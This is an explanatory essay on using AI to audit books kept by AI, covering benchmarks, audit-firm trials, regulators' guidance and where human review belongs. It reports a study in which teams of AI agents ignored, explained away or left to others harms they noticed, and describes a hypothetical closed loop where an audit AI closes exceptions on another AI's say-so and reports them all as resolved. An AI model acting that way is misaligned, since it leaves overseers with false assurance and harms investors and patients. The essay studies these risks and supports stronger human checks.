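Whether recalculation catches an error depends on where the audit AI gets its inputs. To redo the split of the $120,000 pump contract, it needs the price of the pumps without maintenance. If it takes $108,000 from the client's price list, it will confirm the $96,000 recorded for the pumps. But if customers pay $100,000 for pumps without maintenance, the right figure is about $94,500, and the audit AI has repeated the client's mistake even though its arithmetic is correct.

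Audit firms have begun to use agents for this kind of work. In April 2025, KPMG (2025) announced agents that trace recorded expenses to supporting documents, search for unrecorded liabilities and test accrued expenses.

### Looking for unusual entries

Anomaly detection measures how far an entry departs from the rest, so it doesn't need a description of the error. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) gives the example of a hypothetical firm that builds such a tool to look for fraud at a listed retailer. The firm considers two kinds of model. One applies statistical techniques directly to the year's entries and needs no training. The other is a neural network that learns the company's usual patterns from current and past entries, then flags departures from them. With either model, the firm wants the tool to report which features made an entry unusual, because an auditor will investigate an unusual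 amount differently from an unusual account.

Such a model can miss repeated mistakes, so the firm also runs fixed rules. One rule flags pairs of accounts that rarely belong together. The tool combines the results into a score, and auditors follow up every entry that scores above a threshold.

In the example, the tool flags several journals because their amounts are unusual for their descriptions. The auditors find that the amounts are right, but realise that other journals with the same description, which the tool had treated as normal, might be the risky ones. They check those and find genuine transactions recorded under the wrong description. They would have missed this if they had stopped after clearing the flags.

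Some familiar warning signs also stop being useful when AI keeps the books. An entry posted at 3 a.m. is odd if a clerk made it, but a client AI posts at all hours. In the year a company switches from staff to AI, a model trained on earlier entries might flag much of the client AI's ordinary work.

### Contracts, and the FRC's three kinds of risk

In its March 2026 guidance, the FRC divides the risks of audit AI into three kinds. The output may be deficient, for example because the model invented or omitted something. Auditors may misuse good output, for example by mistaking a tool's summary of the leases in a set of contracts for a summary of everything in the contracts. Or the firm's methodology may not comply with auditing standards, even though the tool works and everyone uses it as instructed. That would happen if the firm treated a tool's results as stronger evidence than they are.

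In the FRC's contract-review example, a tool scores sales contracts and auditors test those with high scores. The output can be deficient for several reasons. The firm's instructions may omit an important term. The model may miss the term or misjudge its meaning. The firm may also give the term too little weight. Suppose a contract needs 50 points to be selected, and the pump contract gets 30 for its combined price and 15 for its length. Auditors will not test it, even though the tool read it correctly.

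The hypothetical firm has the model extract the terms in one step and evaluate them in another, cite the passage behind each conclusion, and refer doubtful cases to an auditor. Before release, the firm tests the tool on deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether it refers them to an auditor. Such referrals won't catch a misreading that the model is confident about.

Auditors in the example must also watch for signs of trouble in the contracts the tool did not select. The example doesn't include a random sample of those contracts, which would be the most direct way to measure what the tool misses.

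The FRC is stricter in another example, where a tool summarises board minutes to help auditors assess risk and the firm requires the auditor to read the minutes as well. The firm can accept less review of the contract scores partly because auditors then test the selected contracts themselves.

The FRC's guidance also qualifies the firms' main selling point. AI can test a whole population of transactions, but the result for each item may be less conclusive than traditional testing. An audit AI that scans a million entries may establish that each one has a plausible amount, account and date, whereas an auditor who fully tests one pump sale establishes that the utility ordered the pumps, received them and owes the money. No formula converts a million weak checks into an equivalent number of strong ones, so the FRC leaves firms to judge how much a scan proves. A firm that describes such a scan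 as "testing 100% of transactions" may well mislead its own staff.

### Why estimates are the hardest to verify

An auditor can check the price of a pump against a contract, but no document shows how many borrowers will fail to repay their loans. Suppose the pump maker lends customers money to buy its pumps and has $400 million of these loans outstanding. It must deduct the losses it expects, and a common method of estimating them is:

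expected loss = chance of default × share lost after a default × amount owed

The client AI predicts that 2% of the debt will default and that the company will lose 40% of that, which gives an expected loss of $3.2 million.

To test this figure, the audit AI can build its own range. It compares several years of repayment records with the bank's data and adjusts for economic forecasts. Suppose this gives a reasonable range of 1.5% to 3% for the default rate and 35% to 50% for the loss after default. The expected loss would then be between $2.1 million and $6 million. If an error of $2.5 million would be material, the client's figure could be materially wrong even though it is inside this range, because the best estimate might be $6 million.

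Auditing standards require auditors to include only amounts that the evidence supports when they set a range for an estimate, which narrows some ranges. This requirement doesn't help much with a new type of loan that has never been through a recession, since the evidence supports many amounts. More computing power doesn't help either, because even 100,000 runs of the calculation would not show the audit AI which default rate to use.

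An auditor checking credit losses is judging a forecast, and later events won't fully settle whether it was reasonable. If 3% of the loans default next year, 2% may still have been a reasonable forecast on the information available in December.

This uncertainty also lets managers choose the answer they want. If they take 1.5% and 35%, each assumption is defensible alone, but the expected loss falls by a third. An audit AI can help by comparing the assumptions with last year's and showing the auditor whether they have all moved in the direction that increases profit. It is less useful as a second forecaster if it tends to make the same errors as the client AI.

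*AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can recognise manipulation of this sort, using SEC enforcement cases that covered five patterns of misconduct, including manipulated estimates. One task gave the model management's explanation for a change in profit and asked whether it was the real reason. For example, managers might have credited strong demand for a rise in profit that came from reducing an allowance for losses. Models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families struggled to combine the figures, the explanation and the pattern of misconduct. An auditor's real job is harder than this task, which also supplied the company's later corrected figures, because an auditor would not have had those figures at the time.

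### What 10,178 flags would cost

Even a good test can produce far more flags than an audit team can examine. Suppose that 200 entries in a ledger of 1,000,000 are wrong. The audit AI flags 90% of the wrong entries and also, by mistake, 1% of the correct ones:

200 × 90% + 999,800 × 1% = 180 + 9,998 = 10,178 flags

Only about one flag in 57 is a real error. Reviewing every flag at ten minutes each takes about 1,700 hours, roughly a working year for one person. The test also misses 20 errors. The table shows how these figures change if the test improves or the firm makes it more selective.

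| Wrong entries flagged | Correct entries flagged | Total flags | Real errors among them | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 10,178 | 180 | 1,696 |
| 99% | 1% | 10,196 | 198 | 1,699 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1,180 | 180 | 197 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 200 | 100 | 33 |

Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% adds very little work, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% saves about 1,500 hours. In practice, the only quick way to reduce false alarms is usually to raise the threshold for a flag, which lets more errors through. The last row misses 100 errors, though it looks the most efficient because half of its flags are real. An audit team that judges its tool by how rarely it wastes the team's time will tend to choose a similar setting.

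The firm could instead use another AI to screen the flags. If that AI correctly dismisses 95% of the false alarms but also dismisses 10% of the real errors, 662 flags remain and take 110 hours to review. Missed errors rise from 20 to 38, and would rise further if the two AIs had trouble with the same entries.

The calculation is less discouraging when errors have a common cause. If all 200 come from one misreading by the client AI, an auditor who recognises it once can search for the same pattern and find the rest, including the 20 that the test missed. Auditors of AI-kept books therefore use their time better by reviewing flags in groups, by contract template or type of entry, than by going down a list. However, the firm needs a test other than anomaly detection to find the first such error.

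### How often models raise false alarms

The assumed false-alarm rate of 1% may be optimistic for a language model. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) took the annual financial statements of 43 large US companies, planted a single wrong number in some copies, and asked models whether the statements were consistent. Nine of 14 model runs reported errors in 95% to 100% of the untouched statements. A model that does this will also flag nearly every statement with a planted error, so its detection rate alone would make it look excellent.

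The arithmetic behind most of these false alarms was correct. GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported an error because the statement gave total current assets of $35.0 billion. The difference was other assets that the shortened statement didn't list. Panda's instructions may have encouraged the mistake, since they included a checklist of simplified relationships between the figures. He warns against assuming the models would do as badly with other instructions, and newer models have since been released. The result still shows how much a tool's false-alarm rate can depend on what the firm tells it to look for.

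Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms and found every planted error, but some of those errors were easy to spot because they included fractions of a million in statements that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded them, the detection rate fell to 79%. The test also included only 43 untouched statements, so a model that raised no false alarms could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 8%.

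Panda also tried a program with fixed rules. It raised no false alarms but missed 47% of the planted errors, because they broke relationships that it didn't check. When he increased the number of relationships it checked from 15 to 30, it caught every error but also flagged every correct statement. The extra rules assumed, for instance, that a company's only investments were purchases of equipment.

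### Newer scores on FinAuditing

The much-cited *FinAuditing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 1,102 cases from US companies' filings in XBRL, a format that attaches a standard label to each figure so that software can read it. GPT-4o correctly named the type of error in the relationship between two labels 92% of the time. When models had to find the wrong labels in a filing, the best model found at least one in only 12% of cases. When they had to extract a reported figure and calculate what it should have been, the best score was 13.86%.

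That last score understates how well models did the calculation. The model that achieved it failed to answer in the required format in 71% of cases. The researchers also limited every answer to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, which probably hurt models that write out long calculations before answering.

In a newer test of the numerical task, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2026, *AUDITFLOW*) got very different results. They collected 1,000 new cases and gave AI agents programs that look up the figures and apply the accounting rules. Two agents investigated each case, and a third directed further work if they disagreed. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system correctly identified both the reported figure and what it should have been in 87.7% of cases.

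The rule-checking programs scored 86.7% without any language model. Adding the agents fixed 11 cases and spoiled one. In a smaller test of 300 cases, removing the programs cut the score from 88.7% to 62.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 83.3% to 23.3% with GPT-6.1 Sol. Most of the improvement since 2025 on this kind of task could therefore come from better software around the model. An audit firm should likewise use ordinary programs for any check it can express as a rule.

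The new score is also limited because a rules engine supplied the reference answers, which favours programs that apply the same rules. Every case contained a known error, so the test can't show how often the system would flag a correct filing. Both benchmarks contain only finished filings, with no invoices, delivery notes or bank records, so even a perfect score would not show that an audit AI can tell whether a sale took place.

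### Trials inside the audit firms

KPMG has come closest to testing AI on a complete audit. In a trial called Project Exponential, it used more than 100 agents to audit a company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized companies on the London stock market, while KPMG's accountants carried out the normal audit. The agents, built in four months, gathered and analysed data, documented their work, suggested next steps and drafted conclusions. A partner signed off the experimental audit, but KPMG did not rely on it for its actual audit opinion. The Irish Times carried the fullest account of the trial.

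Cath Burnet, KPMG's head of audit in the UK, said that in several cases the AI went much deeper than the regular team and that it sometimes asked "better questions". That could be useful, since asking a finance director the right question may expose a problem that no scan of the ledger would find. In one area a person had to step in because an agent had failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. People also set the agents' objectives, supplied information about the company and its earlier audits, checked the work periodically, and challenged the conclusions.

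KPMG has not named the company or disclosed the exact size of the team, though it said two partners and a director took part. The published reports also omit how many errors each side found, how many false alarms the agents raised, and how many hours their supervisors spent. ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* reports that KPMG did not respond to a request for more details before publication. KPMG says the system records the agents' work down to individual characters in a document, so the firm should have the data for a much more informative report.

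Andy Hammond, PwC's global assurance leader, says the firm has also run several "parallel audits", in which it tests AI extensively without relying on it. PwC has given even less detail than KPMG. Alkan reports that PwC nevertheless expects to have AI integrated into the whole audit process for 2026 audits.

A parallel audit shows where the AI and the accountants disagree. It can't reveal an error that both missed, because nobody has a list of the errors in a real company's books. But the firms could use the overlap in findings to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the accountants find 40 errors, the AI finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The AI has found 30 of the accountants' 40, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the errors, the total is 50 ÷ 0.75, or about 67. The two sides found 60 between them, so about seven remain. This estimate would be useful, though it would be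 too low if the same errors are hard for both to find.

### Whether firms measure the effect

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve automated tools. All six tested whether a tool worked as intended before releasing it, for example by comparing its output with the expected result. None formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality afterwards. When firms did monitor tools, they mostly counted how many teams used them, typically for licensing purposes, and such counts don't show whether a tool caught any errors.

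The FRC gathered its evidence from April 2024, when the firms used generative AI mainly for chatbots and similar aids, so their practices may have improved since. There seems to be no newer UK review of these practices, as the FRC's *Audit Thematic Reviews* page still listed the 2025 review first in September 2026. The Dutch regulator, the AFM, made AI in audits a supervision priority for 2026 and, as Alkan reports, published 12 "building blocks" for controlling audit tools. These give firms a common standard for governance, data quality and security, but a firm could meet such a standard without knowing how many errors its AI misses.

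Clare Walsh, director of education at the Institute of Analytics, told Raconteur that it's unclear whether firms could ever prove that an AI tool detects everything regulators expect it to. Such proof is probably impossible, but audits don't need it because they aim for reasonable assurance. For that, a firm needs a credible estimate of what its tool misses.

### What a convincing trial would need

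A convincing trial would start with books that a client AI has kept for a full year, so that they contain the errors such a system makes. Accountants would check a large random sample of the entries against original documents to find out how many are wrong. A separate team would then plant more errors in a copy of the books, because the AI's own errors might include few large ones and no fraud.

The planted errors should vary in difficulty and resemble real ones. Panda's fractions of a million show how easy an artificial error can be to spot. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) offers a useful starting point, with 15 types of error that range from missing values to contradictions between distant parts of a document. For an audit, the list would need at least a repeated misreading of contracts, a missing liability, a biased estimate and a fictitious sale with a full set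 of matching documents. The organisers would have to simulate replies from banks and customers, because those replies are the evidence most likely to expose the fictitious sale.

The audit AI should examine these books without knowing which errors the team planted, as well as a set of correct books to measure false alarms. Human auditors should check the same books under a normal deadline for comparison, because nobody publishes a reliable miss rate for human auditors either. An audit AI that misses 15% of material errors might be an improvement. The organisers should run the test at least twice, once with an audit AI that uses the same model as the client's AI and once with one that uses a different model.

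A small trial would give only a rough estimate of how often the audit AI misses errors. If it misses two of 20 planted errors, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. If it misses 30 of 300, the range is about 7% to 14%. The firm should publish the results separately for each type and size of error, because a tool that catches every duplicate payment but no biased estimates could still have a high average detection rate.

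Firms have reasons not to publish their test results. Detailed results could show fraudsters which schemes the tool misses, and a firm that admits to a 10% miss rate may lose clients to one that doesn't disclose its rate. A firm can manage the first risk by reporting broad types of error and keeping its rules and thresholds secret. The risk of losing clients is harder to manage, but a regulator could solve this problem by running the same test on every large firm's tool.

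KPMG plans to extend Project Exponential to as many as 20 larger audits. Planting errors in copies of those companies' ledgers, with their consent, would cost little compared with building the agents. Audit committees could use the results when choosing auditors. According to The Irish Times, a survey by the Centre for Public Interest Audit, a research group for large audit firms, found that 23% of committee chairs have only "limited" confidence in AI. At present, committee chairs have no published miss rate to go by.

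## What people must still check when AI audits AI

Without a published miss rate for the audit AI, an audit committee has to trust the people who supervise it to notice its mistakes. In KPMG's trial, the supervisors challenged the agents' conclusions, but a firm that wants to save money could have its supervisors do much less of this.

### The closed loop

In the pump maker example, the client AI misread the maintenance clause in 1,000 contracts and overstated revenue by $23 million. The audit AI notices that competitors report large liabilities for future service and the pump maker reports almost none, so it sends the company a question. The client AI replies within seconds that the maintenance is an ordinary warranty, and attaches a two-page memo that cites IFRS 15. The audit AI reads the clause the same way, accepts the memo and closes the exception. Weeks later the partner in charge of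 the audit receives a summary listing 640 revenue exceptions, all resolved, and signs the opinion.

EY's AI agents can already send requests to clients, and City AM quotes MHA's chief executive as saying that finance teams use AI for preliminary assessments of accounting treatments. Firms don't publish how often an auditor's AI and a client's AI exchange information with no person in between.

A person could break the loop at any step:

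| Step | What a person could still catch |
|---|---|
| The audit AI chooses its questions | A risk outside its instructions, such as a new subsidiary that rents out pumps |
| The client AI answers | A wrong description of the business: the service manager knows that engineers visit these customers every quarter |
| The audit AI accepts the answer | The misreading itself, by opening one contract |
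| The audit AI writes the summary | One explanation that closed the exception for all 1,000 contracts |
| The partner signs | A company that sells two years of maintenance but owes its customers none |

The partner can catch the error at the last step without any special tool, given some knowledge of the business and a summary that shows the liability. But a summary that reads "640 exceptions, all resolved" omits that figure. Each step passes on less detail than it received, so a person who joins at the end has the least information.

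### Why an answer is weak evidence

Under the PCAOB's evidence standard, an answer from the company is never enough by itself. An answer is stronger evidence when wrong entries are harder to explain convincingly than correct ones. Suppose an exception has a 30% chance of being a real error, and a finance manager can convincingly explain 95% of correct entries but only 40% of wrong ones, because people hesitate, contradict their colleagues or admit they don't know. A convincing answer from the manager then cuts the chance of an error to about 15%. If the client's AI can convincingly explain 99% of correct entries and 95% of wrong ones, a convincing answer from it cuts the chance only to about 29%.

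An auditor is likely to learn less by asking the client's AI a second time than by asking a second member of staff. An auditor who doubts the finance manager can ask the service manager, who has different information and possibly different interests, while the AI would answer again from the same records. Managers also have a reason to answer carefully that no AI has, because knowingly misleading an auditor is a crime in Britain.

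A firm could therefore forbid its audit AI from closing an exception based only on the client AI's answer. The audit AI would have to cite a document that the client AI did not write, or a record from outside the company. If the answer interprets an accounting rule, as in the warranty memo, the exception would go to an accountant.

### Who answers for the audit

Regulators agree that a person remains responsible. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), which announced its March guidance, states that accountability for AI tools and audit quality has not changed. ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* states more fully that the human auditor is always accountable. Mark Babington of the FRC told The Irish Times that auditors must be able to explain how they used a technology, challenge its outputs and stand behind the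 evidence. Richard Moriarty, the FRC's chief executive, says in City AM's *AI will not replace auditors’ judgment, says regulator chief* that the FRC's role is to regulate the people accountable for algorithms, not the algorithms themselves.

India's audit regulator, the National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA), takes the same position in more detail. NFRA's *General Principles for Technology Adoption in Audit* (2026), a staff note from July, calls the auditor's responsibility "non-delegable". An auditor can't blame a tool for a wrong conclusion, a point that Jaspreet Bedi, a partner at the Indian firm Nangia & Co, also made to Financial Express. Under the note, a tool's output becomes audit evidence only after the auditor has evaluated its relevance and reliability, by the same standard as for any other source. NFRA's staff also regard automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's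 output without challenging it enough, as both a quality problem and a possible breach of professional ethics.

The note is not binding, but some of its advice is specific enough to test. Auditors should not accept a tool's "low risk" label without periodically checking items that carry it. They should document how far a person reviewed the output. They should not spend less time on review and challenge because technology has saved them time.

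In the US, the duty to check AI's work follows from general PCAOB standards, which make the engagement partner responsible for the audit and for supervising the people who work on it. *The AI revolution in accounting is real. So is the new risk*, an opinion piece in Accounting Today by a developer of audit AI, reports that the PCAOB's acting chair warned in December 2025 that overreliance on AI threatens auditors' scepticism. It also argues that autonomous AI cannot satisfy the PCAOB's standards on evidence and scepticism. That claim is too strong if it covers every automated test, since the evidence standard allows software to test whole populations. It is more persuasive when applied to judging whether the evidence is enough.

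### Responsibility without the means to check

Naming a responsible person can improve an audit before anything goes wrong. A partner who faces a fine or a ban has a reason to demand more testing, and can refuse to sign. The partner can also press the firm to fix its tools, which no regulator would have time to do for every audit.

The threat of punishment works only if someone is likely to discover a bad audit. At Wirecard, EY reportedly went three years without checking the cash directly with the bank, and this was discovered only in 2020. The maintenance error might never be discovered, because the customers pay their bills and the overstatement reverses as the two-year contracts run out. The audit file also looks complete if the two AIs agree.

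Holding the partner responsible also does little good if the partner has no practical way to find the error. Reading all 640 closed exceptions would take 107 hours at ten minutes each. A partner who has two days for revenue and sees only the summary will sign in good faith, and a larger fine would not change that. In the same two days, the partner could read 30 of the closed exceptions, including the one that covers 1,000 contracts, and still have time to open a contract.

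Audit partners have never checked everything themselves, and for decades they have signed opinions that rest on the work of junior staff. But a manager reviewed that work and the partner reviewed the manager's, and both knew where mistakes were likely because they had once done the junior work themselves. If AI takes over the layers in between, the partner remains legally responsible but loses that support. Investors could still sue the partner, but that would not make the accounts more likely to be right.

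### How people review a machine's work

Human review helps only if the reviewer disagrees with the AI when it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool*, a 2026 paper on AI that examines software for security flaws, summarises decades of research on how well people do this. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an audit, a reviewer who accepts the AI's mistaken conclusion that the warranty memo settles the matter makes an error of commission. A reviewer who never looks at the German subsidiary because the audit AI raised no exception there makes an error of omission.

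The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. Correcting the AI also takes extra work in an audit. Accepting an exception the AI has closed takes one click, while reopening it means reading a contract, writing to the client and perhaps delaying the audit.

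*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a study of 71 people who test generative AI for flaws, found that even these professionals often accepted an AI's assessments and draft reports with little change. Among financial auditors surveyed by Caseware, which sells audit software, 88% saw at least some risk that AI would undermine professional judgment, according to Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust*.

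Other experiments found the opposite tendency, which psychologists call algorithm aversion: people discount advice more heavily when it comes from a computer than when identical advice comes from a person. In *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022), auditors received evidence that contradicted management's estimate, either from a human specialist or from their firm's AI system. Those who received it from the AI proposed smaller corrections, especially when management had based the estimate on relatively objective inputs.

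The experiment was done before auditors used language models every day, and their attitudes may have changed since. A newer study by two of the same researchers, Benjamin Commerford and Jenny Ulla, found that the way a firm describes its AI's ability to adapt affects how much users trust it (summarised in Gies College of Business, 2025).

In an audit, overreliance on AI and aversion to it can both favour the client. Suppose the client's AI estimates loan losses at $3.2 million. If the audit AI's estimate matches, an auditor prone to automation bias will not look further. If the audit AI estimates $6 million, an auditor prone to algorithm aversion may ask for a correction of $1 million instead of the full $2.8 million. In both cases, the accounts can end up closer to management's figure than the evidence warrants. No experiment has tested the two effects together on the same auditors, so this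 risk is plausible but unproven.

One remedy, which researchers call cognitive forcing, is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. According to *Trusting the Tool*, it reduces overreliance. For some reviews, the FRC's guidance similarly suggests that auditors might list the risks of misstatement themselves and then compare their list with the AI's. At the pump maker, the partner could write down a rough figure for the maintenance liability before opening the summary. About 1,000 contracts, each with $23,000 of service still to come, would make $23 million, so a reported liability near zero would be hard to overlook.

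*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks use up scarce time, can become a formality, and can make people stick to a mistaken first opinion. A firm would do better to require a prior estimate for the ten largest judgments in an audit than for every exception.

### Why more agents may check less

Firms could try to replace the missing human reviewers with more agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of agents takes as much care as one agent working alone. Their tasks were not audits, but the results are relevant to any system that divides a large job among agents.

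In the main experiment, the agents had to build a program that decides from patient records whom to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to trade one off against the other. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a project manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. All agents in a team used the same Claude model, and the researchers ran most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times.

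Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from the team's results on a different task.

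To find the cause, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Agents tended to stay within their assigned parts, and when they noticed a problem elsewhere, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to others, a pattern social scientists call diffusion of responsibility.

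The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team in the sepsis task, averaged over the five models. The last column shows how much of that improvement remained after the researchers allowed for differences in testing, discovering and fixing.

| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught than by the ordinary team | Improvement not explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
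| One agent alone | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 12 points |

The safety lead was one programmer agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, stated what the system had to achieve. It did not make agents test more, but it seems to have made their individual decisions more cautious. Using the safety lead and the document together worked most reliably.

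Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, programmers reviewing one another and review by the manager, but the reviews did not reliably help. The gap remained even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Review by the manager resembles an audit in which specialised agents do the work and another agent approves each piece.

The study covers only Claude models, and differences in checking explained the gap less well on the news task. It also used the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the standard, which suits a hospital better than some other settings. Still, audit platforms divide work in a similar way. One agent matches invoices, another reads contracts and a third recalculates revenue. Each can do its part correctly while none checks whether the revenue as a whole makes sense. A firm could assign that check to one agent with access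 to all the evidence, and write down beforehand which misstatements would matter most.

A tool's developers and the people who review its output can also rely on each other to catch errors. Under the FRC's guidance, a firm may tolerate more errors in a tool if people will review its output, and may require less review if the tool did well in tests. Each allowance is reasonable alone, but together they can let an error pass both the tests and the review. The firm has to decide how many errors the reviewers must catch, and measure whether they do.

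### Where the person should come in

Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member, is now chief assurance officer of Oath CPAs, an audit firm built around AI. She says in The Daily Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill* that the firm wants "machine checking machine", with a person involved in the process and accountable for the result. Oath connects directly to clients' accounting systems, document stores and banks, tests every transaction, and does audit work throughout the year, after each monthly or quarterly close. A certified accountant signs the opinion.

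Ho has a business interest in this model but is open about its weaknesses. She worries most about invented AI output and automation bias, and she doubts that anyone will ever be able to complete an audit by pushing a button. The firm's software prompts employees to check particular items so that they don't simply accept finished work. The direct bank connection is a strength because it brings in evidence that the client's AI did not write.

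Grant Thornton's UK firm puts more weight on when people get involved. The Greek business site ot.gr, citing a Financial Times interview, reports that David Gartside, the firm's head of digital, compares the risk to drivers trusting a partly self-driving car too much. If an agent has done nearly all the work, the person who checks the end result may be unable to spot a basic mistake made at the start, so Gartside thinks it isn't enough for the auditor to take over only the last stage. Wendy Russell, who leads the firm's UK audit practice, warns of a race to the bottom if firms compete on fast, cheap automated audits. The firm is testing cognitive forcing with its own auditors.

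Grant Thornton has interests too, since it competes with four larger firms that can spend far more on AI. But its argument about timing is sound, and the closed loop illustrates it. The FRC likewise recommends review at the right points within a workflow, because early errors can multiply. Ho's model could meet this standard if her employees check contracts and exceptions during the year, but not if "accountable" comes to mean only that someone signs at the end.

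In the Centre for Public Interest Audit's *2026 Audit Trust Index* (2026), 79% of the audit users surveyed are somewhat or very satisfied with how auditors use technology and AI. The AI risk they rank highest is that auditors will rely on it too much and become less sceptical. They have more confidence in AI than in auditors to process large volumes of data, but more in auditors on matters of judgment. Among audit committee chairs, 23% have only "limited" confidence, which matters because these chairs appoint and oversee auditors. None of these figures measures whether the AI works, since satisfaction would be just as high if the AI were missing errors that nobody had found yet.

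### Lower fees and fewer juniors

A client can see what an audit costs but not how many errors it misses, so competition tends to focus on price. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026) reports that KPMG International, which coordinates KPMG's national firms, asked its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on savings from AI and threatened to replace it unless the fee fell significantly. The fee fell 14%, from $416,000 to $357,000. KPMG also argued that its books were fairly simple and that the auditor already knew them well, so AI may not explain the whole reduction.

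Fees have not generally fallen yet. In a survey of the European market published in November 2025, Ideagen Audit Analytics found that average fees had risen in every country but one. Only 65% of respondents to the CPIA's survey are satisfied with fees, down 16 percentage points from a year earlier. Oath says it charges 25% less than traditional firms.

When an audit fee falls, human work can fall by a larger percentage. Suppose an audit costs $1 million, of which $900,000 pays for people and $100,000 for technology. If the fee falls by 25% and the technology bill doubles, $550,000 is left for people, 39% less than before. Losing those hours may not harm the audit if they were spent copying figures between spreadsheets, but it does if they were spent reading contracts and challenging the finance director.

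Junior auditors have also learned the job by copying figures and opening contracts. The Daily Upside's *Accounting’s AI Boom Is Widening the Experience Gap* cites an internal PwC presentation, first reported in 2025, that projected a cut of about a third in US junior hiring by 2028, for reasons that included AI and offshoring. Jack Castonguay, who teaches accounting at Hofstra University, says that students can't tell what an AI got wrong or missed if they don't know the right answer. He expects simulated audits to replace part of the lost experience, as flight simulators do for pilots, and thinks employers should regularly test staff without AI.

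Simulations can teach people to recognise known errors, but not how a particular client behaves when its managers are under pressure. The loss of expertise would also take years to appear, because today's partners learned on manual audits and can still recognise a strange answer. The juniors whom firms don't hire now would have become partners in the late 2030s. The FRC's guidance mentions the erosion of human expertise as an organisational risk but does not address it, because it covers only the quality of individual audits.

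### What different human checks would catch

Since people can't review everything, a firm has to decide where their time does the most good.

| Human check | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Redoing a random sample by hand | A misreading that both AIs repeat in many contracts | A single fictitious sale |
| Planting errors in the review process | Reviewers who approve whatever they receive | Types of error that nobody thought to plant |
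| Setting scope and materiality | A subsidiary or risk that no agent examined | Mistakes inside the areas the agents did examine |
| Inspection by a regulator | A firm whose human review exists only on paper | Most audits, because inspectors select only a few |

Suppose the pump maker signed 20,000 sales contracts in the year, including the 1,000 with the misread clause. An auditor picks 60 at random from those the audit AI passed and works out the revenue from each using the original documents. The chance that the sample contains at least one misread contract is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. At an hour per contract, the work takes a week and a half.

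Seeing the AI's answer first makes a large difference to whether an auditor finds an error. Suppose an auditor who works without it recognises the error in 80% of the affected contracts, but one who has read the warranty memo recognises it in only 20%. If these chances are independent from one contract to the next, the first auditor finds the problem 91% of the time and the second 45%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the firm should hide the AI's answer until the auditor has finished. Junior staff could do much of this work under supervision, which would restore some of the training they have lost.

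The sample is nearly useless for detecting the false €1.2 million sale in Germany. It has a 0.3% chance of including that contract, and reading the contract would not reveal that the sale is false. To detect it, the firm needs evidence from the customer, the carrier or the warehouse, and a person should decide which sales are important enough to require such evidence.

An audit firm can use planted errors to test its reviewers as well as the AI. The firm could insert 30 wrongly closed exceptions into a copy of the audit file and count how many the reviewers reopen. If they reopen only 12, the firm can't rely much on their approval. Planted errors also help reviewers stay alert, which is hard when real errors are rare. If one closed exception in 500 is wrong, a reviewer who reads 25 a day will see a real error about once in 20 working days. The firm must keep the planted items out of the client's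 ledger and remove them before anyone relies on the file.

Scope and materiality also need human judgement. An agent can calculate 5% of profit, but a person has to judge whether investors in this company care more about profit, debt or the growth of one division. If the audit AI excludes the German subsidiary because it brings in only 3% of revenue, no later test will find the false sale. Instructions can also be too narrow. In one of the FRC's examples, a firm instructs its tool to evaluate a company's controls one by one but doesn't instruct it to look for weaknesses they share, so the tool's overall assessment may be too favourable. At the pump maker, such a tool might rate a preparing agent and an approving agent highly without taking into account that both run on the same model.

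Regulators' inspections come after the opinion, so they can't protect investors who have already relied on it. They also reach few firms. NFRA (2026) covered ten in its current cycle. In the US, Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports fewer enforcement actions in 2025 than in 2024, though audit committee chairs still use inspection reports to compare firms. In January, the British government dropped a bill that would have replaced the FRC with a more powerful regulator.

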